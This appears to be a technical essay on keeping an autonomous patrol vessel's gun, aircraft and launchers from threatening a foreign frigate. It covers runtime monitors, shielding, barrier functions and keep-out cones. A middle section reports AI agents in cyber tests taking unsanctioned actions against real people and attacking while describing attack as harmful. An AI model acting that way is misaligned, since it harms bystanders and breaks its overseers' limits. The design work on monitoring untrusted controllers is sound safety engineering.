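A navy can prevent an autonomous vessel from aiming a gun at another ship by not fitting one. It loses little by doing so if it wants only positions and photographs of passing ships, and the crew of a nearby frigate can confirm with binoculars that the vessel has no gun. If the navy instead fits the gun and leaves only the ammunition ashore, the gun cannot fire but can still swing towards the frigate, whose crew cannot see that the magazine is empty.

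A physical interlock leaves the gun aboard but holds it still. It can be a steel pin through the mount, or a switch that cuts power to the motors until a release arrives on a separate wire. It has so few states that technicians can test it completely before each patrol. But it receives no information about the frigate's position. Warships have long used mechanical cut-outs to stop guns firing into their own masts, which works because a mast doesn't move relative to the gun mount. A gun locked fore and aft will point at the frigate whenever the vessel's bow does. The designer could instead lock the barrel at a steep upward angle, which keeps it from pointing at ships, though it could still point at helicopters.

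The interlock also delays firing. If a person ashore has to approve the release over a satellite link, a shell fired from four kilometres away will probably arrive before the gun is unlocked.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

To keep a gun or an aircraft clear of a moving frigate without disabling either one altogether, the vessel needs software that tracks the frigate. The mission software already tracks it, but is too complicated for anyone to prove correct. The usual workaround is runtime assurance, which lets an untrusted controller run a vehicle for as long as a simpler one could still take over in time.

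*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a student pilot who fainted while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the aircraft was diving, and it would have worked the same way with a neural network at the controls.

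The classic version, called the Simplex architecture, consists of an untrusted controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switching rule. On the patrol vessel's small aircraft, they could repeat this cycle many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "fly towards the frigate at 20 metres per second".
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be if it carried out that command for one cycle and the backup controller then took over.
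3. If the backup could still keep every limit from there, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup controller flies the aircraft until there is a safe margin again.

The switching rule is the hard part, because the monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no limit now from the smaller set of states where the vehicle can also avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the smaller set because it can no longer avoid the crash.

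Suppose the aircraft must stay at least 500 metres from the frigate. Before it stops getting closer, it will cover a further distance

S = v·τ + v²/(2a)

where *v* is the speed at which the gap shrinks, *τ* is the delay before the backup takes effect and *a* is the braking acceleration. With a speed of 20 metres per second, a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, *S* is 60 metres, so the monitor must switch at 560 metres. If the frigate is also steaming towards the aircraft at 10 metres per second, *S* rises to about 128 metres. Hovering then fails as a backup, since the frigate would keep coming. The aircraft has to back away at the frigate's own speed.

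This arrangement reduces verification work because engineers have to prove only the monitor, the backup and the switching rule. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the untrusted controller, but warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in that controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that engineers need not verify even the backup controller in advance if the system checks its proposed actions during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

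A monitor can still fail with the software it is meant to check. If both run on one processor, a crash or a malware infection can disable them together. *S3A* (2012) therefore puts the backup controller and the switch on a separate chip. *Certified Control* (2021) likewise treats a monitor as trustworthy only if designers isolate it and its check is enough to ensure safety. A second copy of the planner's image-recognition software would add little protection, because learned components are prone to faults that affect every copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason for using different algorithms or sensors. On the patrol vessel, the monitor could locate the frigate by radar while the planner relies on cameras.

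A navy also cannot buy a finished switching rule, because engineers have to design one for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. Each rule also rests on assumptions about the other side. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for a possible formation flight test, requires the system to keep the aircraft safe only when the lead aircraft's speeds and turns are "reasonable". The test team could brief the lead pilot beforehand, which a navy cannot do with the crew of a foreign helicopter.

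### Why the backup action must not threaten anyone

In most work on runtime assurance, a backup action is good enough if the vehicle survives it and harms nobody. Under an encounter restraint, it must also not look threatening to the frigate's crew, who will see the backup action but not the command it replaced. Many commercial drones climb to a set height and fly straight home when they lose their radio link. If the frigate lay between the small aircraft and the patrol vessel, this would take the aircraft directly over the frigate. Cutting power to the gun's motors has a similar flaw, because the barrel stops wherever it is pointing and may sweep across the frigate's bridge when the patrol vessel next turns.

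A backup chosen for one restraint can break another. For example, stopping the engines keeps the vessel from closing on the frigate, but stopping in the frigate's path risks a collision. Designers therefore have to test each backup against every restraint. For the small aircraft, a gentle level turn away from the frigate and a wide route home would probably work. The gun should turn back to its resting position in whichever direction avoids pointing it at the frigate, even if that takes longer.

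### Limits inside the planner, and shielding

Designers can also build the limit into the planner, so that the monitor has to intervene much less often. But the planner's version of the limit shares code with the rest of the planner, so a bug elsewhere can disable it, and a reviewer who wants to be sure it works has to examine the whole program again after each update.

For controllers that learn by trial and error, the equivalent technique is shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions at every step, which amounts to a limit inside the planner. A shield placed after the learner replaces its chosen action only if that action is unsafe, as a runtime monitor does.

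Engineers can calculate the list of safe actions in advance. They describe the environment as a set of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each action, a program then calculates how low the probability of disaster could be if the learner acted as safely as possible afterwards. The shield removes actions for which this probability is too high. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds, one with lava beside a slippery path and another with an opponent that tries to catch the learner. The calculation assumes that the opponent makes its best possible moves, so the learner can train on its task instead of learning to escape by being caught.

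On the patrol vessel, the designer would treat the frigate as the opponent and assume that it manoeuvres as awkwardly as its engines and rudder allow. This cautious assumption will rule out many courses a human captain would consider harmless. The shield is also much harder to compute than one for a grid, because real ships' positions and speeds vary continuously and several ships may be present at once. It can prevent only what the designer has described as a disaster, so if the description covers only distances and gun angles, the shield will not stop the small aircraft from flashing its lights at the frigate's bridge.

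Designers should also add the shield before training begins, because Krasowski and Althoff's ship-steering programs reached their goal far less often when the shield was added only after training.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, has flown learned controllers under hard limits. Its main protection is a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said of the seconds after a trip that "things still look like they're going bad initially". Such a recovery could unsettle a nearby frigate's crew as well as the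 test pilot.

The USAF Test Pilot School kept the safety trips unchanged when it installed learned controllers with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2022. Because the trips did not depend on those controllers, engineers could revise a controller and fly it again within hours, an official told AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

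Learned controllers first flew the jet in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the controllers spent two weeks in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) describes nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

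The controllers also had to follow training rules, which keep mock combat from becoming dangerous. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied controllers, gives two of the criteria for stopping a fight: descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The school's commandant said in a statement carried by The Debrief that the learned controllers broke no training rules. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

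These reports come from the organisations that ran the tests, and they are better evidence about the controllers than about the limits. The closest reported pass was twice the minimum separation that Shield AI gives, so the tests did not show what would happen if a controller pushed right up to that limit.

A later campaign on the same aircraft did test limits that way. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits of a filter called Guardrails. The filter uses barrier functions, a mathematical way of measuring how close a vehicle is to a limit, and blends two commands:

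u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup

The number *λ* is almost 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the safe set, so the pilot loses control gradually. The backup is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from forbidden airspace without changing its altitude and so keeps it within several limits at once.

The filter passed all 14 tests over five flights. While the pilot steered towards the boundary, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of forbidden airspace in the others. It capped the load on the pilot at 4 g, four times the force of gravity. The measured load exceeded the cap by fractions of a g because the filter limited only the command, and the aircraft overshot it. A designer who wants a gun to stay at least 20 degrees from a frigate should therefore set the command limit somewhat wider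 than that.

Near the altitude floor, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A small aircraft that did this at the edge of its permitted distance from a frigate would not break any limit, but its repeated short approaches could worry the crew.

A human was flying in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a learned controller with a similar filter, but only on a simulated X-62A.

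Since then the flight tests have become more realistic. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things still missing from the X-62A. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a learned controller had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*, 2026). Another controller used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In April the school tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) does not report how often these rules intervened. By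 July an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that lets the pilot return to human control with a switch, according to DARPA (2026).

The limits in these tests protect aircraft and the people in them. None prevents a controller from appearing to attack, because in a dogfight the controller is supposed to point its gun at the other aircraft. The X-62A tests are good evidence that independent limits can contain a learned controller in fast, close flight, but weaker evidence that they would work on the patrol vessel, which would need different limits and has no safety pilot aboard.

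### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an early filter for armed machines in the late 2000s. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to regulate the speed of steam engines. The filter sits between the software that chooses an action and the machinery that carries it out, and examines only lethal actions.

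The governor turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and checks them against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It suppresses the attack if a prohibition applies or if no order requires the attack. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to others. Arkin's design requires permission from two people to change the prohibitions that come from the laws of war.

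Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy troops at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another run, the governor found a release point for a bomb that spared a hospital and an apartment building but could have killed the people in a taxi.

Critics doubted that such a filter could obtain the facts it needs. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage requires human judgement. Arkin had acknowledged that telling civilians from combatants was a major assumption of his work, but he expected engineers to solve that problem. The taxi example illustrates the problem of weighing deaths against advantage, since the governor's decision depended on a table of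 acceptable damage levels that the designers had filled with invented values.

Encounter restraints largely avoid both objections. If the patrol vessel must not aim at any contact it has not confirmed as friendly, its monitor only has to measure an angle, not identify combatants or put a value on lives. But the governor would be of little use here, because it filters attacks and aiming is not yet an attack. After the governor blocked an attack, the simulated drone resumed its mission. A patrol vessel that did the same could correctly hold its fire throughout an encounter while still tracking the frigate with its gun.

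### What training and instructions can add

A training penalty can teach a controller to avoid only the forbidden acts that its designers thought to penalise. The early dogfighting programs beat human pilots in simulation, five fights out of five according to Defense News. Those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, as programme officials explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added those rules before real flights began.

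In later flights, pilots found that Shield AI's controller closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to range. Engineers added the rule to training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Training therefore works well when someone notices a fault and reports it. A foreign frigate's crew will not report faults to the navy operating an autonomous vessel, so that navy would have to find them in advance, for example by sending the vessel to meet its own frigates and asking their crews what alarmed them.

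Written instructions are easier to change than anything else in the table. An officer could add "keep the gun pointed away from foreign ships" to a language model's orders minutes before a patrol. The model may also apply the sentence sensibly in cases that no formula covers, which makes instructions attractive for vague items such as simulated attacks. But no one can guarantee that the model will obey.

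Recent tests of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks give reason for doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to the institute's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. The institute later replayed the scenario, and its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. When the model was asked separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful.

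Dunton (2026) points out in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the models were not running in their commercial configurations. Attacking computers is also very different from steering a ship. Even so, the tests undermine the idea of checking an instruction by asking the model whether aiming at a frigate would be wrong, because a model that answers correctly may still aim at one.

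A model may also act on a false description of its situation. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models were told during an outside partner's test that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The same mistake could happen at sea if someone left a gunnery-exercise setting on and the vessel then met a foreign frigate. A monitor at the gun mount would block the aim in either case, provided the exercise setting could not switch off the monitor too.

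Designers should use penalties and instructions to reduce the number of forbidden commands that reach the monitor, but should never rely on them alone to keep those commands from reaching the gun.

### Where a restraint sits in existing military software

Two American military standards already separate mission software from the systems that control the vehicle. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lets the service buy an aircraft from one company and the software that chooses its tactics from another. Smith (2026) reports in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A fighter has switched mid-flight from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own. An encounter restraint built only into Shield AI's software would have stopped working after the switch.

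The US Navy's equivalent is the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), which divides a vessel's systems into a vehicle controller, payloads and mission autonomy (Defense Standardization Program, 2020). The patrol vessel's gun and radar would be payloads. Seapower (2019) lists separate interfaces for managing sensors and effectors (devices that act on the outside world, such as weapons) and for manoeuvring the vehicle. These interfaces are natural places for monitors. The aiming monitor belongs between the effector interface and the gun mount, and the distance and speed monitor belongs in front of the vehicle controller. Any supplier's mission software would then have to send its commands through these monitors.

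The gun mount must also accept commands only from the monitor. UMAA uses a publish-subscribe system, in which every component that subscribes to a type of message receives a copy. If the monitor and the mount both subscribed to the planner's aiming commands, the gun could begin to move while the monitor was still checking them.

Someone also has to be responsible for the restraint. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that aircraft manufacturers in the Air Force's programme for uncrewed fighters integrate the mission software with the flight software. They could therefore install the monitors as well. But Smith says the two kinds of software are separated so that the service can update mission software without affecting airworthiness, and an aircraft can point its gun at a foreign ship and still be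 airworthy. Unless the buyer lists encounter restraints among the vehicle's own requirements, the restraints could easily end up in the replaceable mission software.

An order from shore to release the gun has to cross between two systems. UMAA covers only functions aboard the vessel, and the Navy is developing the operators' control system separately, according to PEO USC (2024), the office that manages its uncrewed vessels. The order should go directly to the monitor, because if it passed through the mission software, a fault there could produce a release that nobody had ordered.

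## Keeping weapons from pointing at a ship or aircraft

Designers can reuse much of the technology behind a warship's mechanical cut-outs to keep the patrol vessel's gun from pointing at a foreign frigate, but they have to adapt it because the frigate moves.

### Cut-outs and limit stops

The U.S. Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes the firing cut-out, a mechanical device that stops a gun from firing at its own ship. On medium-sized guns, its main part is a cam, a metal disc that turns as the gun swings left or right. A pin presses on the disc and slides between its centre and its edge as the barrel rises and falls, so every direction of the barrel corresponds to one point on the disc. The disc is raised at the points where the barrel would be aimed at the ship's own structure. When the pin rides onto a raised area, it pushes a lever that breaks the firing circuit.

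Navy yards cut each cam for a specific gun. Workers put a sighting instrument in the barrel, turned the gun in steps and recorded the lowest safe elevation at each bearing. After installing the cam, they connected a voltmeter to the unloaded gun's firing circuit and moved the barrel in and out of the danger zone to check that the reading dropped to zero inside it. Ships had fired into their own superstructures many times, and according to the textbook, all of these accidents resulted from badly cut cams or neglected maintenance.

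A firing cut-out leaves the gun free to move, but a limit stop restricts its movement. According to *System Alignment*, part of a later Navy manual, a limit stop cuts power to the motor when the mount approaches a "nonpointing zone", and a cam controls how quickly the mount slows down.

An encounter restraint on aiming needs the limit stop, because a cut-out, like Arkin's governor, blocks firing but would still let the gun follow the frigate. Modern software can have the same gap. The US Army lists "programmable no-fire zones" among the features of its CROWS remote gun mount, but the gun might still be able to point into a zone where it cannot fire.

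The old devices also allowed for delay. For most guns, the textbook required a clearance of a few inches between the line of the barrel and the ship's structure, but for 40 mm guns it required 8 degrees, because these guns kept firing for a moment after the cut-out tripped. The cams described in the later manual respond to the mount's position "plus lead", so they act on where the gun is about to be.

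### The keep-out cone

A forbidden zone that follows a moving frigate can't be cut into a metal disc, so a computer has to redraw it many times a second from the frigate's radar track. The zone widens as the frigate comes closer, and it can move to cover the direction in which a stationary gun is already pointing. The voltmeter test is also much less useful here, because it can show that the switch works but not that the track is right.

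Spacecraft engineers have a well-developed way to describe such zones, because direct sunlight can blind or damage a telescope. *Constrained Attitude Reorientation Maneuver of Spacecraft based on Path Planning* (2026) distinguishes keep-out constraints, which stop an instrument from pointing at a bright object, from keep-in constraints, which keep a device such as a solar panel pointed at one.

A keep-out cone is the range of directions around an object into which an instrument may not point. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, define it with the same kind of arrows as the aiming formula, here *g* along the barrel and *c* towards the frigate. The gun is outside the cone when

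g · c < cos θ_min

where *θ_min* is the cone's half-angle, the angle between its centre line and its edge. For 18 degrees, the product has to stay below 0.95.

The half-angle has to include a safety buffer and an allowance for the width of either the sensor's view or the target. In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) add half the sensor's field of view to the buffer. Their simulated sensor has a 60-degree field of view and a 10-degree buffer, so its centre line must stay at least 40 degrees from the sun. A gun barrel points in a single direction, so the allowance is instead half the target's apparent width. A frigate seen from the side at close range fills a good part of the horizon.

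The sun is also easier to avoid. Astronomers know its position years in advance, and in the simulation by McQuinn and colleagues it moves around the spacecraft at about 0.06 degrees per second. A frigate passing 200 metres away at 10 metres per second changes bearing almost fifty times as fast.

### How wide the cone has to be

A swinging gun needs room to stop, just as the small aircraft does, and the formula is the same with angles in place of distances, plus allowances for the frigate's width and the tracking error. The angle *θ* between the barrel and the frigate's centre must satisfy

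θ > a + e + w·t + w²/(2d)

Here *a* is half the angle that the frigate covers, *e* is the largest error in the measured direction, *w* is the speed at which the angle shrinks, *t* is the delay before the brake takes effect, and *d* is the braking deceleration. The last term is the angle through which the gun turns while it slows to a halt.

In this example, the frigate is 120 metres long and lies broadside to the patrol vessel, the error is 1.5 degrees, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the mount brakes at 60 degrees per second squared. These values are assumed, not taken from a real mount. The table compares a mount that turns at 30 degrees per second with one limited to 5.

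| Part of the angle | 1,000 m, 30°/s | 1,000 m, 5°/s | 200 m, 30°/s | 200 m, 5°/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the frigate | 3.4° | 3.4° | 16.7° | 16.7° |
| Tracking error | 1.5° | 1.5° | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| Travel during the delay | 6.0° | 1.0° | 6.0° | 1.0° |
| Braking travel | 7.5° | 0.2° | 7.5° | 0.2° |
| Total | about 18° | about 6° | about 32° | about 19° |

At 1,000 metres, most of the fast mount's angle comes from its own movement, and the speed limit removes two-thirds of the total. At 200 metres, the frigate itself accounts for most of the angle, so slowing the mount helps less. The table probably understates the angle at 200 metres, because it treats the tracking error as a fixed angle. If the radar misplaces the frigate by 26 metres, the error is 1.5 degrees at 1,000 metres but more than 7 degrees at 200.

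The angle a mount turns through while braking grows with the square of its speed. SIG SAUER's *Remote Controlled Weapon Station* advertises a small machine-gun mount that turns at 90 degrees per second. With the same delay and braking, that mount would need a margin of about 90 degrees on each side of the frigate at 1,000 metres, which rules out half the horizon. A mount that fast presumably brakes harder, but a designer who buys it for its speed should also ask the maker for its braking figure.

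The speed *w* includes every motion that shrinks the angle, not just the motor's. If the patrol vessel turns at 3 degrees per second while its motor turns the gun the same way at 5, the barrel swings toward the frigate at 8 degrees per second. A monitor that measured only the motor's speed would brake too late.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed zone of 18 degrees is wasteful, because the gun needs so much room only when it is swinging towards the frigate at full speed. A gun at rest needs about 5 degrees, enough for the frigate's half-width and the tracking error. A control barrier function, the method behind the Guardrails filter on the X-62A, lets the monitor use the smaller angle safely. It measures the room that remains after allowing for braking, and for the gun it can be

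H = θ − (a + e) − w·t − w²/(2d)

when the barrel is moving towards the frigate. When the barrel is moving away or standing still, the last two terms drop out. The gun is safe as long as *H* is zero or more.

The braking term is necessary because a motor cannot change the barrel's angle instantly. It changes the barrel's acceleration, which changes its speed, which changes its angle. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2021) accounts for this lag in systems whose motors or thrusters have limited strength. Its simplest formula adds the square of the speed divided by twice the guaranteed deceleration, as here, but with the signs reversed. The paper proves that a system that starts on the safe side of this limit always has a permitted command that keeps it there.

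The monitor then limits how fast *H* may fall:

dH/dt ≥ −k·H

The constant *k* sets how abruptly the monitor acts. If *k* is 2 per second and 10 degrees of room remain, *H* may fall at up to 20 degrees per second. When 1 degree remains, it may fall at no more than 2 degrees per second, and at zero it must not fall at all. Each cycle, the monitor calculates which motor commands meet this condition and passes on the one closest to the planner's request. The gun therefore slows smoothly near the frigate and moves freely elsewhere. With the assumed values, a gun that is 5 degrees outside its limit may approach at no more than 15 degrees per second.

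Because the monitor checks the gun at intervals, it also has to account for how far the gun can move between checks. At 30 degrees per second, a barrel moves 3 degrees in a tenth of a second. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) derives conditions that keep a system safe between updates and tests them on a simulated spacecraft that has to turn. For the gun, the simplest approach is to add the interval between checks to the delay *t*.

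Yang and Ben-Larbi measured how much a filter of this kind adds to training. They trained a program to turn a simulated spacecraft and penalised it for pointing a telescope into a keep-out cone. The trained program still pointed the telescope into the cone in 2.66% of 10,000 test runs. With a filter between the same program and the motors, it never did. The filter raised the average turn time only slightly, from 27.8 to 28.5 seconds. With a much larger safety margin, the average rose to 37 seconds and more turns failed to settle in time.

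These simulations had a single stationary cone and no outside disturbances. They are strong evidence that a penalty is not a hard constraint, but weaker evidence of how a filter would perform on a small ship among moving contacts.

### Several contacts at once

Each contact has its own value of *H*. Suppose that two frigates lie 1,000 metres away and 30 degrees apart. Fixed zones extending 18 degrees to either side of each ship would overlap, so the gun could not point anywhere between them. A barrier function would allow the gun to rest midway, with about 10 degrees to spare on either side.

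Resting there is unwise, though, because the space can close. At 200 metres, each frigate alone requires a motionless gun to point about 18 degrees away from it, so the same two ships would leave no room between them. The barrel would then have to sweep across one of them to get out, unless the monitor raised it above both ships before turning it. *Spacecraft Attitude Control with Nonconvex Constraints* (2019) avoids such traps by assuming that no two exclusion cones overlap. Spacecraft designers can often make that assumption, but it may fail at sea because foreign ships move independently.

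### What angle looks safe from the frigate

The formula ensures that the barrel points away from the frigate, but the frigate's crew may not be able to tell. If a 2-metre barrel points 6 degrees to one side of an observer, the observer sees only about 20 centimetres of its length from side to side. From 1,000 metres, through binoculars that magnify seven times, this looks about as large as the smallest letter a person with normal eyesight can read on an eye chart, and the movement of both ships makes it harder to see. At 18 degrees the visible length is three times as great, and a lookout has a fair chance of seeing that the gun points elsewhere.

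A slow mount that can safely point 6 degrees from the frigate may still look as if it is aimed at her. Designers should calculate both the angle the mechanism needs for safety and the angle an observer needs to see that the gun is pointing away, and use the larger. They can measure the second cheaply by anchoring the vessel off a friendly ship and asking her lookouts, who don't know the settings, where the gun is pointing.

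### The camera fixed to the gun

If the patrol vessel's best camera sits on the gun mount and looks along the barrel, the vessel cannot use it to identify the frigate without pointing the gun at the frigate. In the spacecraft engineers' terms, keeping the camera on the frigate is a keep-in constraint, and keeping the barrel off it is a keep-out constraint.

A wide-angle view lets a camera that moves with the gun see a ship without the barrel pointing at her, though in less detail. With a 44-degree view, a frigate just fits at the edge of the picture while the barrel points 18 degrees away from her centre. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, she would cover about 300 pixels, or 40 centimetres of ship per pixel. That is enough to tell a frigate from a tanker but probably not to read her name.

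A separate camera on a mast removes the conflict. The gun can stay still while the camera turns, zooms in and follows the frigate, so the frigate's crew sees only a camera move. The mast camera also sees further because it is higher. However, it adds weight, cost and another device to stabilize, and the gun still has to turn toward the target if a person later authorizes its use. At a top speed of 30 degrees per second, a 90-degree turn from rest takes about three and a half seconds.

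Some mounts can already aim the camera separately from the weapon. Kongsberg's *PROTECTOR RS4* describes a mount with a "Detached Line of Sight", which keeps the camera on a target while the weapon moves. This helps the gunner when, for example, a grenade launcher has to point well above a distant target to reach it, because a camera fixed to the barrel would lose sight of the target. A designer could use the same mechanism to let a patrol vessel watch a frigate while its gun points elsewhere. This works only if the camera can turn far enough from the barrel. Even then, someone watching from a kilometre away might take the whole assembly for a gun that has turned towards them.

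Stowing the gun gives the frigate's crew the clearest signal, because they can recognise a barrel locked in place under a canvas cover more easily than one pointing 20 degrees away. But a stowed gun takes the longest to bring into use, and unless the vessel has another camera, it loses its best view of every contact when the gun is stowed.

A slower mount allows a smaller angle between the gun and the frigate, so the gun camera can zoom in further while the frigate stays at the edge of the picture, though it still cannot point directly at the frigate. A speed limit also needs no information about the frigate's position, and an engineer can build it into the motor's power supply, where a software fault cannot remove it. However, a 90-degree turn at 5 degrees per second takes 18 seconds, which is far too long in an attack unless a release also lifts the speed limit.

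For the patrol vessel, the best combination is a mast camera and a gun that stays at rest. The vessel then relies little on the barrier function, which is an advantage because that function depends on the radar track and the resting gun mostly doesn't.

### Launchers, torpedo tubes, flares and dropped objects

INCSEA and CUES treat missile launchers and torpedo tubes like guns that a ship can aim. That was reasonable in 1972, but many newer weapons steer themselves after launch, so an observer can learn little about the target from the direction of the launcher.

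| Device | What the frigate's crew can see before launch | What a designer can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher that turns | Its direction, and sometimes whether it is loaded | Angle and speed, as for a gun |
| Fixed missile canisters | Almost nothing that changes | Launch command |
| Vertical missile cells | An open hatch, mainly from the air | Hatch and launch commands |
| Torpedo tubes on deck | Tubes that swing out over the side | Movement out of the stowed position |
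| Torpedo tubes in the hull | Nothing, though sonar may pick up the doors opening | Door and launch commands |
| Flare and decoy launchers | Usually nothing | Launch command and direction |
| Load under an aircraft | The load, but not whether it is about to fall | Release latch and point of impact |

A launcher that turns can use the gun's keep-out cone, and the Navy's manual already applies one family of cut-outs to "guns and launchers". Fixed canisters usually point out to the side, so a rule about their angle would restrict the ship's heading. If the patrol vessel carried them, it would have to change course whenever the frigate passed in front of them, and these turns could look stranger than canisters pointing at the frigate, so it makes more sense to block the launch command. For vertical cells, which always point at the sky, opening a hatch is the equivalent of swinging a gun.

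Deck torpedo tubes on many ships lie along the hull until the crew turns them outwards. An observer who sees them turn can tell that the ship is preparing to fire, but not at whom. The restraint should therefore keep the tubes stowed during any encounter, whatever their angle to the frigate. When self-steering munitions are launched without a tube or rail, only their course shows where they are aimed.

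Flares need a narrower block than missiles do. Raynova finds that the INCSEA agreements Moscow signed after those with the United States, Britain and Germany also ban launching signal rockets towards the other side's ships or aircraft. CUES discourages the same act. But ships also communicate with flares, and Naval Technology reported when CUES was adopted that it has navies fire green, yellow and red flares in various situations. A monitor that blocks every launch would remove one of the few signals an uncrewed vessel can send if its radio fails. The designer could fit a signal launcher that points steeply upwards and away from the frigate, and still block all decoys, which ships normally fire when they expect a missile.

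For objects dropped from the air, the monitor has to consider where the object will land. An object released at height *z* from an aircraft flying level at speed *v* lands, if air resistance is small, at a distance

x = v·√(2z/g)

ahead of the release point, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 120 metres and 25 metres per second, it falls for about five seconds and lands roughly 125 metres ahead. A monitor that measured the distance from the aircraft to the frigate could permit a drop that hits her. The frigate also moves about 50 metres in that time if she is steaming at 10 metres per second. During an encounter, the simplest safe rule is to cut power to the release latch. An aircraft with nothing underneath it is better again, because the frigate's crew can see an empty rack but cannot see whether a latch has power.

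### When the track, the deck or the geometry fails

If the radar loses the frigate, the monitor must allow for movement in any direction. A ship that can make 15 metres per second could be anywhere within 150 metres of her last position after ten seconds. At a range of 1,000 metres, that uncertainty adds almost 9 degrees to each side of the cone. After a minute it adds 64 degrees, and a few seconds later no horizontal direction is certain to be clear. The monitor should therefore move the barrel away from the frigate's last known position while the cone is still narrow, and then raise it, rather than leave the gun where it is.

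Even with a perfect track, a slow mount may be unable to avoid pointing at a fast aircraft. A helicopter that passes 200 metres away at 80 metres per second changes its bearing by about 23 degrees per second at the closest point. A mount limited to 5 degrees per second could not turn away fast enough, and the same would be true if the helicopter passed at any distance below about 900 metres. The designer could limit the mount's speed only when the barrel moves towards a contact and let it move away at full speed. The limit would then depend on the track again, so the designer would give up some of the simplicity that made the slow mount attractive.

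Waves cause a similar problem. If the vessel rolls 15 degrees to each side every eight seconds, a barrel that points over the side rises and falls with the deck at up to 12 degrees per second. The elevation motor must be able to move at least that fast to hold the barrel steady against the horizon, so a speed limit of 5 degrees per second should apply only to the training motor. The monitor must also use the vessel's motion sensors to calculate the barrel's direction relative to the horizon, because an angle measured from the deck could be wrong by as much as 15 degrees.

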